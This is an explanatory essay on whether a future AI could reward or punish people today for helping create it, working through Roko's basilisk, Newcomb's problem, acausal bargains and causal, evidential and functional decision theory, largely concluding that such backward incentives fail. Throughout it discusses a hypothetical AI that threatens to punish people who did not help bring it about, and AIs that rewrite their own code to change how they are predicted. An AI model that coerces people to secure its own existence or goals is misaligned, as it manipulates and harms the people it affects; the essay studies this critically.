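# Can a future AI give people today a reason to help it? Evidential, timeless and functional decision theory on rewards and punishments for past acts

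## The argument and the two puzzles it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Since 2010, people interested in it have argued over whether an artificial intelligence that does not yet exist could give people living now a reason to help it. The argument is that the AI would reward those who helped create it, or punish those who did not, and that people today can foresee this and act accordingly.

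A reward or punishment of this kind is a backward incentive, because the act it targets is already past when the AI delivers it. People use backward incentives too. A general who takes a city may reward the citizens who opened the gates, and some of them may have opened the gates because they expected a reward. The AI's case is odd because the AI does not exist yet. It has sent no message, and it cannot change what anyone did before it began to run. People today have only a forecast of its behaviour. That forecast is worth acting on only if the AI really would deliver the reward or punishment, and it is not obvious what the AI could gain by doing so once the act is past.

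### Roko's post and its reception

The best-known form of the argument comes from LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. On 23 July 2010, a user named Roko published a post there titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He had a benevolent AI in mind. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had described a goal for such an AI, roughly to pursue what humanity wants while leaving room for moral progress. Roko asked how an AI with that goal would treat the people who could have helped create it.

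Roko reasoned that such an AI should, by its own values, want to have existed sooner, because people die every day whom it could have saved. He argued that money for work on existential risk (the risk of catastrophes that would end humanity or ruin its prospects) makes the AI's safe arrival more likely, and that people would give more if they expected punishment for giving too little. He wrote that the AI might therefore have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than their whole disposable income. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act one may not want to perform later.

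Roko added that the AI would single out people who had thought about this argument, because they had the best chance of modelling its reasoning. In his account, a donor who gave less than he could might fare worse than someone who had ignored the matter.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal, not that people should give more. In pursuing human values, the AI would do something that those values condemn. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, an outside site critical of the forum, quotes him as asking for a change of plan to "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". He also offered worried donors a way out, which gave the post its title. They could buy a lottery ticket, firmly resolve to give away any winnings, and trust that some branch of a many-branched quantum universe contains a winner.

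Yudkowsky answered with an angry comment, deleted the post and its discussion within hours, and banned the topic for more than five years. He later said that he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct, but he feared that some variant might be and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. In 2014 he said the main obstacles were that the AI has nothing to gain by following through and that nobody today knows enough about such an AI for its threat to work. Most commenters had rejected the reasoning from the start, usually objecting that an AI that already exists would see punishing past decisions as a waste of resources.

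Many later accounts reverse this. In 2014, a writer for *Slate* said that at least some members of the forum believed every premise of the argument. According to LessWrong's account, this version began a few months after the deletion, when an anonymous editor of an outside article inferred from Yudkowsky's comment that the forum agreed with Roko. The ban kept members from answering on the forum, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. Its editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and mistook a criticism of Yudkowsky's AI project for an advertisement.

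LessWrong is a party to this dispute, so what it publishes about its own members deserves some caution. But its critics at RationalWiki concede that neither the forum nor its founder believes the argument. They do document that the idea distressed some people. Roko wrote that it had given one person at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation now called MIRI, terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky's deletion notice mentioned psychological harm to some readers.

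RationalWiki's editors also complain, more fairly, that LessWrong's leading writers accept nearly all the premises of Roko's argument. But an argument can fail even if most of its premises are true. Removing everything the argument doesn't need makes it easier to find the premise that fails.

### Alice and Bob

The argument does not need the lottery, the charity or even the superintelligence. LessWrong gives a reduced form with two agents, Alice, who lives earlier, and Bob, who lives later. Bob is a program that does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice has Bob's source code, so she knows exactly how he will respond, although he does not exist yet. If she is also certain that he will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to leave the money. Bob has said nothing to her, so her knowledge of how he will respond takes the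 place of an offer or a threat.

Alice's money reaches Bob, but nothing he does can causally affect her at the time she decides. His response must still matter to her. She may live long enough to receive it, or she may care about what happens after her death.

An exchange of this sort is an acausal bargain. Each party acts on a prediction of the other, and at least one of them cannot send the other a message or causally affect it. LessWrong's entry on "acausal trade", the forum's term, explicitly includes cases where one agent is in the other's future. Alice and Bob cannot rely on courts or on each other's fear for their reputation, as parties to a contract can, so the bargain holds only to the extent that each can predict the other.

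LessWrong's Bob both rewards and punishes. We can distinguish the two once we specify how Bob would treat Alice if the question of her help had never arisen, which we call "leaving her alone".

| | Reward version | Punishment version |
|---|---|---|
| Alice helps | Bob gives her something good, at a cost to himself | Bob leaves her alone |
| Alice does not help | Bob leaves her alone | Bob does her harm, at a cost to himself |

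The reward and punishment versions can look the same to Alice. In both, she does better by helping, and the difference can be arbitrarily large. They differ for Bob, who has to use resources on a reward if Alice helps and on a punishment if she refuses. The public argument over Roko's post has been almost entirely about punishment, but the reward version relies on the same kind of foresight, and an objection to threats may not refute it.

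Critics often compare the argument to Pascal's wager, on which a person should live as though God exists because the possible punishment and reward are so large. RationalWiki's editors make this comparison, as does the title of the anthropologist Beth Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*. But unlike Pascal's bettor, who does not need to work out what God would gain by carrying out the punishment, Alice must work out what Bob would gain by responding to her choice. If he has no motive to respond, she has no reason to expect that he will.

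### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

When Bob's turn comes, Alice has already acted on a forecast of what he would do. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this situation, Newcomb's problem, since Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state it with the following figures in *Functional Decision Theory*.

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, meaning someone who acts on a forecast of another's choice, has already either put the million in box B or left it empty. She put the million there if and only if she forecast that the agent would take only box B. Her similar predictions in the past were right 99% of the time.

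The case for taking both boxes is that box B is already full or empty, and either way the agent ends up $1,000 richer if she also takes box A. The case for taking only box B is that people who do so nearly always find a million dollars in it, while people who take both nearly always find it empty.

The other puzzle is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the agent plays against a psychological twin. The two reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know it. They choose in separate rooms without communicating, so neither choice affects the other.

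The possible results for the agent are the same in both puzzles:

| The agent receives | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | She takes both boxes and box B is full | She defects and her twin cooperates |
| $1,000,000 | She takes only box B and it is full | She cooperates and so does her twin |
| $1,000 | She takes both boxes and box B is empty | She defects and so does her twin |
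| $0 | She takes only box B and it is empty | She cooperates and her twin defects |

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. A cooperating twin corresponds to a full box, and defecting corresponds to taking both boxes. The agent can't cause her twin to cooperate, and she gains a thousand by defecting whether the twin cooperates or not, but her choice is very good evidence of what the twin does.

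Bob's position in the reward version resembles that of the agent in front of the boxes. Alice has already paid or not paid, just as the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. The cost of Bob's reward corresponds to the $1,000, which he can keep without losing any money Alice has paid him. Alice corresponds to the predictor, except that she has a stake in the outcome and a decision of her own to make.

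The twin dilemma is relevant because Roko's argument treats Alice and Bob as something like twins. According to LessWrong, if Alice models Bob accurately, she has in effect a copy of his source code in her head, so their decisions match. This is a large assumption because, unlike twins, who are already alike, Alice has to know Bob well enough to reproduce his reasoning, and Bob has to know that she does.

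### What the decision theories disagree about

The theories that people bring to these puzzles share a starting point. An agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and the expected utility of an act is the average over its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, if act) × U(outcome)

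If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, a one-in-ten chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 100. The dispute is over what "if" means in the formula.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. The calculation holds fixed anything the act cannot affect, such as the contents of a box that the predictor has already filled. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. EDT evaluates each act using the probabilities she would assign to outcomes on learning that she had done it, whether or not the act causes those outcomes.

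In the family of logical decision theories, an agent treats her choice as the result of a computation or a rule, and takes into account that other agents may run or predict the same one. Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) by 2009 and set it out in a 2010 paper. An agent who follows TDT decides as if she were setting the output of the computation she carries out, wherever that computation runs. The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An agent who follows UDT acts on the policy that looked best before she observed anything, where a policy is a rule that fixes what she does for each thing she might observe. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT), the successor of TDT, asks which output of her decision function would give the best outcome.

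In Newcomb's problem and in the twin dilemma, an agent who follows CDT takes the extra thousand. Agents who follow EDT or FDT give it up, though for different reasons. Which of them chooses well is still in dispute, and according to LessWrong, CDT has the most adherents among working decision theorists. This disagreement matters for the argument about a future AI because a Bob who follows CDT would spend nothing on rewarding or punishing a decision already made, and an Alice who could read this in his source code would have no reason to pay him. A defender of backward incentives therefore has to assume that at least Bob follows a rival theory.

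Such an argument can be judged in a fixed order. The first step is to write the bargain down as two decisions, Alice's and Bob's, with numbers, and look for a motive on each side. The second is to work out what EDT recommends to each party, and then what TDT and FDT recommend. An AI that would be rewarding people for its own creation needs separate treatment, because it already exists by the time it can reward anyone. The next question is how much Alice would have to know about Bob before her forecast could give him any reason to respond. Threats and rewards then need separate verdicts, because someone who does well to accept an offer may still do well to ignore a threat. The last step is to test two premises, that one of the parties might be a simulated copy without knowing it and that a future AI would reason by any of these theories in the first place.

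## Write the bargain down as two decisions

The argument involves two decisions. Alice first decides whether to help Bob. Later, once he has either received her help or gone without it, Bob decides whether to reward her. Neither can make the other's choice, so each needs their own reason. A bargain that would benefit both can still fail because one of them has no reason to keep it.

Suppose that Alice loses 10 units of utility by helping Bob, and he gains 100. If he rewards her, he loses 20 and she gains 50. If she does not help, he leaves her alone. Bob will exist whatever Alice does, which sets aside the harder case in which her help brings him into existence.

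| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice helps and Bob rewards her | 40 | 80 |
| Alice helps and Bob does not reward her | −10 | 100 |
| Alice does not help | 0 | 0 |

If both keep the bargain, Alice ends up 40 better off and Bob 80 better off than if nothing had happened. Their units need not be comparable, because the argument never adds them together. Bob's 20 is his net loss from giving the reward, after subtracting anything he likes about rewarding people. If his programmers had made him so grateful that he enjoyed giving the reward more than he minded what he gave up, he would reward Alice for its own sake, and we wouldn't need an unusual decision theory to explain why.

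### What Alice has to believe

Alice certainly loses 10 if she helps, and she gains 50 if a reward follows. Let p be the probability that Bob rewards her, given that she helps. Then

EU(help) = 50p − 10

Not helping gives her 0, so she does better by helping if p is above 0.2.

This probability has to account for the chance that Bob never exists, doesn't find out who helped, or prefers to keep his resources. If Alice thinks he has a 50% chance of existing and would know that she helped, she should help only if she thinks he would then be more than 40% likely to reward her. If she gives him a 10% chance of existing, she should not help even if she is sure that he would reward her, because the reward is then worth only 5 to her on average.

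A larger reward lowers the threshold. If the reward were worth 1,000 to Alice, a probability just above 0.01 would be enough. But Bob will usually have to give up more to provide a larger reward, and that makes him less likely to deliver it.

Alice can do this calculation whichever decision theory she follows. Bob would reward her because she had helped, so the reward would be an effect of her act, and CDT counts effects. To Alice, the bargain looks like an ordinary investment. The difficulty is with Bob's decision, because his reward comes after her help and so cannot cause it.

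### What Bob does if he follows CDT

Game theorists usually solve a problem with two moves by starting from the last one, a method called backward induction. Suppose Alice has helped. Bob already has his 100, and his choice now can't change whether he received it. He will have 80 left if he rewards her and 100 if he doesn't, so under CDT he should not reward her.

Alice can foresee this. If she knows that Bob follows CDT and has nothing else to gain from paying, her p is zero, and she would lose 10 by helping and get nothing back. She does not help, and both of them end up with 0. Bob would have preferred the outcome where they both keep the bargain, which is worth 80 to him, but he can act only after Alice has decided.

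In the 2014 statement that LessWrong reprints, Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to Roko's argument. He was writing about a threat, but the reasoning applies equally to a reward. He added that an AI would much rather have people believe it will respond than spend resources on responding. In the example, Bob's best outcome is the 100 he gets if Alice wrongly expects a reward.

Yudkowsky did not think this obstacle settles the matter, because it relies on CDT. Many writers deny that two rational players must defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, and he pointed out that most of their reasons also count against the claim that Bob must keep his 20. A defender of the argument can therefore reject CDT or look for something that would make even a CDT agent pay.

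### How ordinary promises become credible

People are often in Bob's position. A customer who has received the goods would be better off keeping the money, yet most customers pay, for reasons that the table leaves out.

A contract changes the payoffs. If a court would make Bob pay damages of 30 for breaking his promise, he compares a loss of 20 with a loss of 30 and rewards Alice. Reputation can have the same effect. Suppose ten more people will decide whether to help Bob after seeing how he treated Alice. Each kept bargain is worth 80 to him, so he has up to 800 to gain by spending 20 on her. Similarly, the general who rewards citizens for opening their gates may want the next city to open its gates too. This motive weakens if everyone knows which city is the last. The general has no reason to reward that city's citizens, and the citizens of the city before it may work that out.

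Bob could also bind himself by handing the reward to a trustee before Alice decides, with instructions to release it if she helps. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. He calls it uncontroversial that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should bind herself to take one box, if she can do so before the predictor makes the forecast. CDT also recommends this, because binding herself at that point is a cause of the forecast.

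Software agents may be unusually good at showing others what they will do. An introduction to logical decision theories on LessWrong mentions three ways for agents to learn what others will do: public commitments, machine agents with known code, and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically). If Bob were running today, he could publish his code so that Alice could read the line that rewards her.

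An AI that does not yet exist has none of these means when Alice decides. It has signed nothing, it has no record for her to consult, and it cannot bind itself. Roko wrote that the AI may have "precommitted" to its response, but an agent can precommit only once it exists. By then, the people Roko worried about will have already given or kept their money.

Despite the delay, reputation may still give Bob some reason to reward Alice. Once he exists, he may want to bargain with others, and rewarding her could show them how he treats people who help him. CDT would recommend this because the reward would have useful effects. How strong this reason is depends on how much a powerful AI still needs from others, and on whether it could win their trust more easily, for instance by showing them its code.

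People alive today can also make promises on the AI's behalf. A company might sell shares in its AI's future earnings. Programmers who share Bob's future goals might write the reward into his code and publish the code before Alice decides, because at that point committing to the reward gives up 20 to gain 100. Alice would then have a good reason to help, but it would come from people she can talk to and hold to account. The argument about a future AI is supposed to work without any such arrangement.

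### Whether a CDT agent would rewrite itself

A more ambitious defence relies on the AI's ability to change its own program. A CDT agent can see that it loses valuable bargains because of how it makes decisions. Bob might therefore rewrite himself as an agent that keeps its bargains, and Alice could foresee this and rely on him, even though he starts out with CDT.

A CDT agent would make some changes of this kind. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a CDT agent that knows someone is about to copy it and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent's program causally affects what the copy will do. If the agent keeps CDT, both will defect and each will get 1. If it rewrites itself to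 cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

Now suppose the agent misses this chance, and both copies can rewrite themselves after the copying. Under CDT, neither should do so. Neither can now affect the other's program, and defecting brings one more unit than cooperating whatever the other does. The agent's goals and the game are the same as before, but its choice no longer affects what is copied.

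Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow whatever plan it judges, at the time of rewriting, to have the best effects. The new program would do well in problems of this type that begin after the rewrite, but would still do badly in those that began before it. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT because they think a correct theory of rational choice should recommend its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept the result and hold that it can be rational to choose differently at different times. Alice doesn't have to take a side, because she needs to know only what a CDT agent would do, and both sides agree about that.

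The date of the rewriting is only a rough guide to which forecasts count. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an encyclopedia entry named after the new program, that program acts as if it controls only things that both match its choices and are effects of its creation. The program takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor studied the program itself. It takes both boxes if she instead studied the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would write. Her forecast may be equally accurate in both cases, but the rewriting helped cause it only in the first.

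Suppose Bob considers such a change on his first day. Carol, who will live later, will read his new program before she decides whether to help him. With a rule that rewards her, he loses 20 and gains 100. With a rule that rewards Alice, he also loses 20 but gains nothing, because she made her forecast before he existed. By CDT's standard, the best program therefore has him keep his bargains with Carol but not reward Alice.

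CDT gives Bob a motive to write the exception because it holds Alice's past forecast fixed. The exception saves him 20 if she has helped, and he loses nothing by it if she has not. One could object that if Alice foresaw the rewriting, she would have foreseen the exception too and would not have helped, but this treats her forecast as varying with what Bob does now.

An agent can avoid the problem by planning ahead if it exists early enough. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) mention a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor bases her forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, however early in life the agent decides. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) notes that an agent cannot modify itself early if it does not exist. He was discussing a different bargain, in which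 an agent serves values that it might have been born with, but the same limit applies to Bob, because he cannot rewrite himself until after Alice has acted.

### The Retro Blackmail problem

Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem that shows how far back this limit reaches. It involves a threat, but the question is whether a CDT agent would change itself to be predicted differently.

They begin with a simpler case, in which an AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for her honesty has its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She has built a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending her $100 million. She does not want to lose her own money, so she will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay.

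If the virus is already out, a CDT agent will pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, which she would not do if the AI were certain to refuse. So a CDT agent will bind itself to refuse if it can do so before she obtains its code, and she will then see that the threat is useless.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the AI's original code, from before it made any changes to itself, and the AI knows she has it. The AI gets a chance to rewrite itself after she has taken the code but before she decides whether to release the virus. Her forecast takes this chance into account. Since she has not yet decided, it might seem that the AI could still influence her decision by rewriting itself.

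CDT still advises against the change. The researcher will base her decision on what the original code would do, and nothing the AI does now can alter that code. The AI has two possibilities to consider:

- If the original code leads her to expect payment, the virus is coming anyway. An AI that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million, and one that has not will lose $100 million.
- If the original code leads her to expect a refusal, she will not release the virus, and the change makes no difference.

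By this reasoning the change can only do harm, so the AI declines it. The researcher follows the same steps from the original code, concludes that the AI will still be willing to pay, and releases the virus. The AI loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein add that an AI that was certain of being blackmailed would pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from making the change for it, because the change would raise its expected loss by $50 million.

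The AI would decline the change even if it could make it before the researcher took the code, as long as she later obtained the original version. By CDT's standard, any time after the AI first starts running is too late for the change to help.

Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with an agent that treats the original code as another instance of itself. This agent reasons that the instance the researcher is analyzing faces the same question and will reach the same answer. If both make the change, the researcher expects a refusal and doesn't release the virus. If both decline, the researcher releases it. The agent therefore makes the change. An agent with a logical decision theory reasons this way. A CDT agent would not turn itself into one, because by CDT's standard this way of reasoning loses money in exactly these cases.

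Like the researcher, Alice must base any forecast of Bob on what she knows about him before he runs. But the stock-market AI suffers because the researcher can tell that it will pay, while Bob loses his 80 because Alice can tell that he will not. Each would be better off if the forecast had been different, but each finds that changing itself now would only leave it worse off.

### An AI that starts with another theory

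These results concern changes that a CDT agent would choose to make to itself. But an AI might get a logical decision theory from its programmers or acquire one in training, whether or not a CDT agent would have chosen it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an FDT agent has no need to bind itself, since it already acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. If Bob were an FDT agent, Bob would not have to rewrite anything before considering whether to reward Alice.

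This reply means giving up the claim that every sufficiently capable AI would come to keep such bargains by improving itself. That claim would have made the argument much stronger, because Alice could then have predicted Bob's behaviour from his intelligence alone. But Soares and Fallenstein argue that an intelligent system has reason to get better at pursuing its aims by its present standard of what counts as the best action, and would not by default replace that standard. They say that EDT has a similar instability. Alice therefore needs some information about how Bob will begin, or about how others will change him.

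Alice should help only if the probability of a reward is above her threshold of 0.2. A Bob who follows CDT and has no reputation to protect adds nothing to that probability. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob will exist and thinks there is a one in four chance that he will start with some other theory. She should then help only if a Bob of that sort would reward her more than 80% of the time. But rejecting CDT does not by itself commit him to spending 20 on help he has already received.

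## What evidential decision theory tells each party

An agent who follows EDT can treat her choice as evidence about a forecast that she did not cause. This gives Bob a possible motive for rewarding Alice that CDT denies him. Whether he really has it depends on the probabilities in EDT's formula:

V(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | act, observations) × U(outcome)

The vertical bar means "given", so the probabilities take into account both the act and everything the agent has already observed.

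In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whether the agent takes one box or two. If the agent takes only box B, she finds the million when the predictor was right. If she takes both, she has a sure $1,000 and finds the million only when the predictor was wrong:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

With R at 0.99, these come to 990,000 and 11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. They are equal when R is 0.5005, so the predictor has to be right only slightly more than half the time for EDT to recommend one box. Nozick presumed everyone would take both boxes if she were right only 60% of the time. The statistician Neal thinks many people would still take one (*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, 2026). He also argues that a predictor could pass the threshold without fantastic powers. She could sort people by education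 or medical history and predict whatever most people in each group had chosen before.

A predictor may be better at recognising one kind of person than the other. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives a condition that allows for this. EDT recommends taking one box if

P(she predicts both | agent takes both) − P(she predicts both | agent takes one) > small prize / large prize

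With the usual prizes, the ratio on the right is 0.001. Suppose the predictor expects two-boxing from 70% of two-boxers and 69% of one-boxers. She is wrong about most one-boxers, but the difference of 0.01 is still ten times what EDT requires.

### Bob before and after he looks

Suppose Bob has just started running and does not yet know whether Alice helped him. He can bind himself to a policy of rewarding her if she did. He believes that she forecast him fairly well, so he thinks it 90% likely that she helped if he adopts the policy and 10% likely if he does not. Her help is worth 100 to him and the reward costs him 20, so

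V(adopt the policy) = 0.9 × (100 − 20) = 72

V(do not adopt it) = 0.1 × 100 = 10

EDT recommends that Bob adopt the policy. Adopting it does not cause Alice to help, but learning that he had adopted it would be good news for Bob, because Alice probably helps the sort of AI that adopts it.

The correlation could be much weaker. Bob rewards Alice only if she has helped, so he should adopt the policy whenever he thinks her help is more than 1.25 times as likely if he adopts it as if he doesn't. If he puts the probability of her help at 10% without the policy, it must be above 12.5% with it. If he puts it above 80% without the policy, no correlation can be strong enough, because the probability with the policy would have to exceed 100%. Strong indirect evidence that Alice helped can therefore remove his reason to adopt the policy before he sees any record of her help.

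Now suppose Bob looks and finds that Alice helped. The formula takes this observation as given, so rewarding her is worth 80 and keeping his resources is worth 100. Under EDT, he should therefore keep his resources. Because he already knows that she helped, rewarding her would give him no further evidence of it, however accurate her forecast was.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same reversal in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a ride if she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. After reaching the city, an agent who follows EDT keeps the money, because she is already safe and would learn from paying only that she was $1,000 poorer. If she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. EDT also recommends taking both boxes in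 Newcomb's problem when the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. An FDT agent pays the driver and takes only the box with the million.

EDT therefore supports a backward incentive only while the person or AI giving the reward doesn't know what the other party did. Bob also has to bind himself during that time, because he would abandon a mere intention as soon as he saw the record. He would give up as much as 62 (72 minus 10) to avoid seeing it before he could commit. Yudkowsky and Soares count this kind of behaviour against EDT, pointing out that an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold.

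This is a problem for an AI that learns about the world from human records, because it may know who helped before it first considers the question. Even if Bob knows only how much help he received and not who gave it, he still lacks a motive. His policy can then be evidence only about who the donors were, and he gains nothing from the help having come from one set of people rather than another.

Alice's threshold is still 0.2, but EDT, unlike CDT, counts her own choice as evidence about whether Bob will reward her. Suppose she thinks there is a 15% chance that Bob rewards people who help him. If she believes that she and Bob reason alike, finding herself willing to help might raise this to 25%. Helping is then worth 2.5 to her under EDT and −2.5 under CDT. But if she already knows that Bob follows EDT and will learn whether she helped before he commits to rewarding her, her p is zero and her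 willingness to help can't raise it.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Alice needs to know how Bob will decide, which may differ from how he should decide. But if she expects a capable AI to settle on the correct decision theory, the arguments for and against EDT should affect her forecast.

The usual counterexample to EDT is the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion develop. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent who doesn't know whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

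Smoking can't harm her, so CDT recommends it. Simple applications of EDT recommend abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. If everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did, smoking would be worth 11,000 and abstaining 990,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. Yet almost everyone thinks she should smoke, and Neal says he knows of no one who disagrees.

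Defenders of EDT usually answer that the agent has misread her evidence. If the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, her desire for a cigarette is already evidence that she has the lesion. Once she has noticed this desire, or "tickle", smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke. Ellery Eells extended this defence to people who feel no particular tickle. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), he held that a "metatickle" is available to them, because a common cause can affect a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows these fully, her act is no further evidence of the cause.

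The defence is a problem for anyone who wants to use EDT to support backward incentives. Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem and concluded that an EDT agent with full self-knowledge should take both boxes. An AI that could inspect its own goals and beliefs might be such an agent. If Bob already knows everything about himself that Alice's forecast was based on, adopting the policy gives him no further evidence that she helped. The probability of help is then q either way, so he expects 80q if he adopts the policy and 100q if he keeps his resources. Under EDT, he would keep them even before he looks to see whether she helped.

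Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT but think the smoking lesion is a poor objection to it. If everyone in the problem followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that worries the agent would not exist. The problem works only if she lives among people who decide differently from her, and doesn't know this or her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers stop using the smoking lesion and look for cases where self-knowledge doesn't help.

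### Managing the news

The philosopher David Lewis made the more general complaint behind the smoking case when he accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, takes this to mean that EDT favours acts that bring good news even if another act would leave the world better.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the complaint with a choice between $1 and $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making the agent do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck her, so EDT recommends the $1. She therefore keeps taking the $1, which keeps her belief true.

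Soares and Fallenstein offer a more expensive example, which they call Evidential Blackmail. It again involves a stock-market AI and an honest researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message in only two cases:

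- There is no scandal, and she predicts that the AI will pay.
- There is a scandal, and she predicts that the AI will refuse.

The message explains all this and asks for the money, without revealing which case has occurred. An AI that follows EDT pays. Given the message, paying means that there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means that there is one and a loss of $150 million. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, and an AI known to pay attracts the message whenever there is none:

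| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that pays | Receives the message and pays $100 million | Receives no message and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| AI that refuses | Receives no message and loses nothing | Receives the message and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Both suffer from the scandal equally often. The AI that pays also loses $99.6 million on average for nothing.

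Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with a householder and a rumour of termites. They point out that an EDT agent pays even if she understands her own beliefs and desires perfectly, because her reason for paying comes from the terms on which the letter was sent. Others have tried to repair EDT by letting the agent reconsider after learning which choice she was leaning towards, but Soares and Fallenstein judge these attempts largely unsuccessful.

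A defender of EDT could correctly reply that, among AIs that have received the message, those that pay lose less. But if the stock-market AI could bind itself before the researcher made her prediction, EDT would have it compare the two averages in the table and bind itself to refuse. Bob's choice also depends on when he acts. He binds himself to pay if he acts before looking, and keeps his resources if he acts afterwards. In both cases, an observation leads the agent to abandon a policy that looked much better by EDT's own standard a moment earlier. An AI that loses $100 million to anyone who carefully chooses what news to give it also gives its owners a good reason to replace its decision theory, which makes EDT a less reliable basis for Alice's forecast.

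### Why one-boxers end up richer

The best-known argument for EDT is that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem nearly always leave richer than two-boxers. Allan Gibbard and William Harper phrased the one-boxer's taunt as "Why ain'cha rich?" *Newcomb University* quotes Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, comparing the certainty that one-boxing makes people richer to the certainty that fire burns.

Two-boxers answer that they never had the chance to be rich. The predictor had left box B empty before they chose, so they got the most they could, $1,000. One-boxers had $1 million in box B and could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A friend who could see into box B would want the agent to take both, whatever she saw.

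The philosopher James Joyce concludes that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this assumes what he has to prove. A predictor who paid people for choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet would unfairly reward a bad method of deciding. But Newcomb's predictor cares only about what people choose, however they decide, and anyone can choose one box.

Sjölander shows that part of this disagreement depends on which comparison one makes. He imagines a policy-maker who could have a whole population follow one decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would leave people with more money on average. EDT would if teaching people CDT instead raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by more than the small prize divided by the large one.

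This condition concerns whether changing the agent's decision theory would change the prediction, whereas his earlier one concerned only how well her choice matches the prediction. A predictor who goes only by age and schooling might be accurate today but fail to notice that everyone had just learned a new theory. One-boxers would then lose $1,000 each and gain nothing. The predictor's past accuracy would be enough for an EDT agent to take one box, but it would not show that following EDT makes people rich. Bob has the same problem if Alice would have made the same forecast whatever theory he followed.

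### Bets on the past

Ahmed also has an argument that doesn't involve a predictor. Suppose that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything people do. An agent must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If she takes Bet 2, then P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, then P is false and she loses $1, so EDT recommends Bet 2. But her choice can't affect the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. Ahmed argues that CDT must therefore recommend Bet 1, which is certain to lose.

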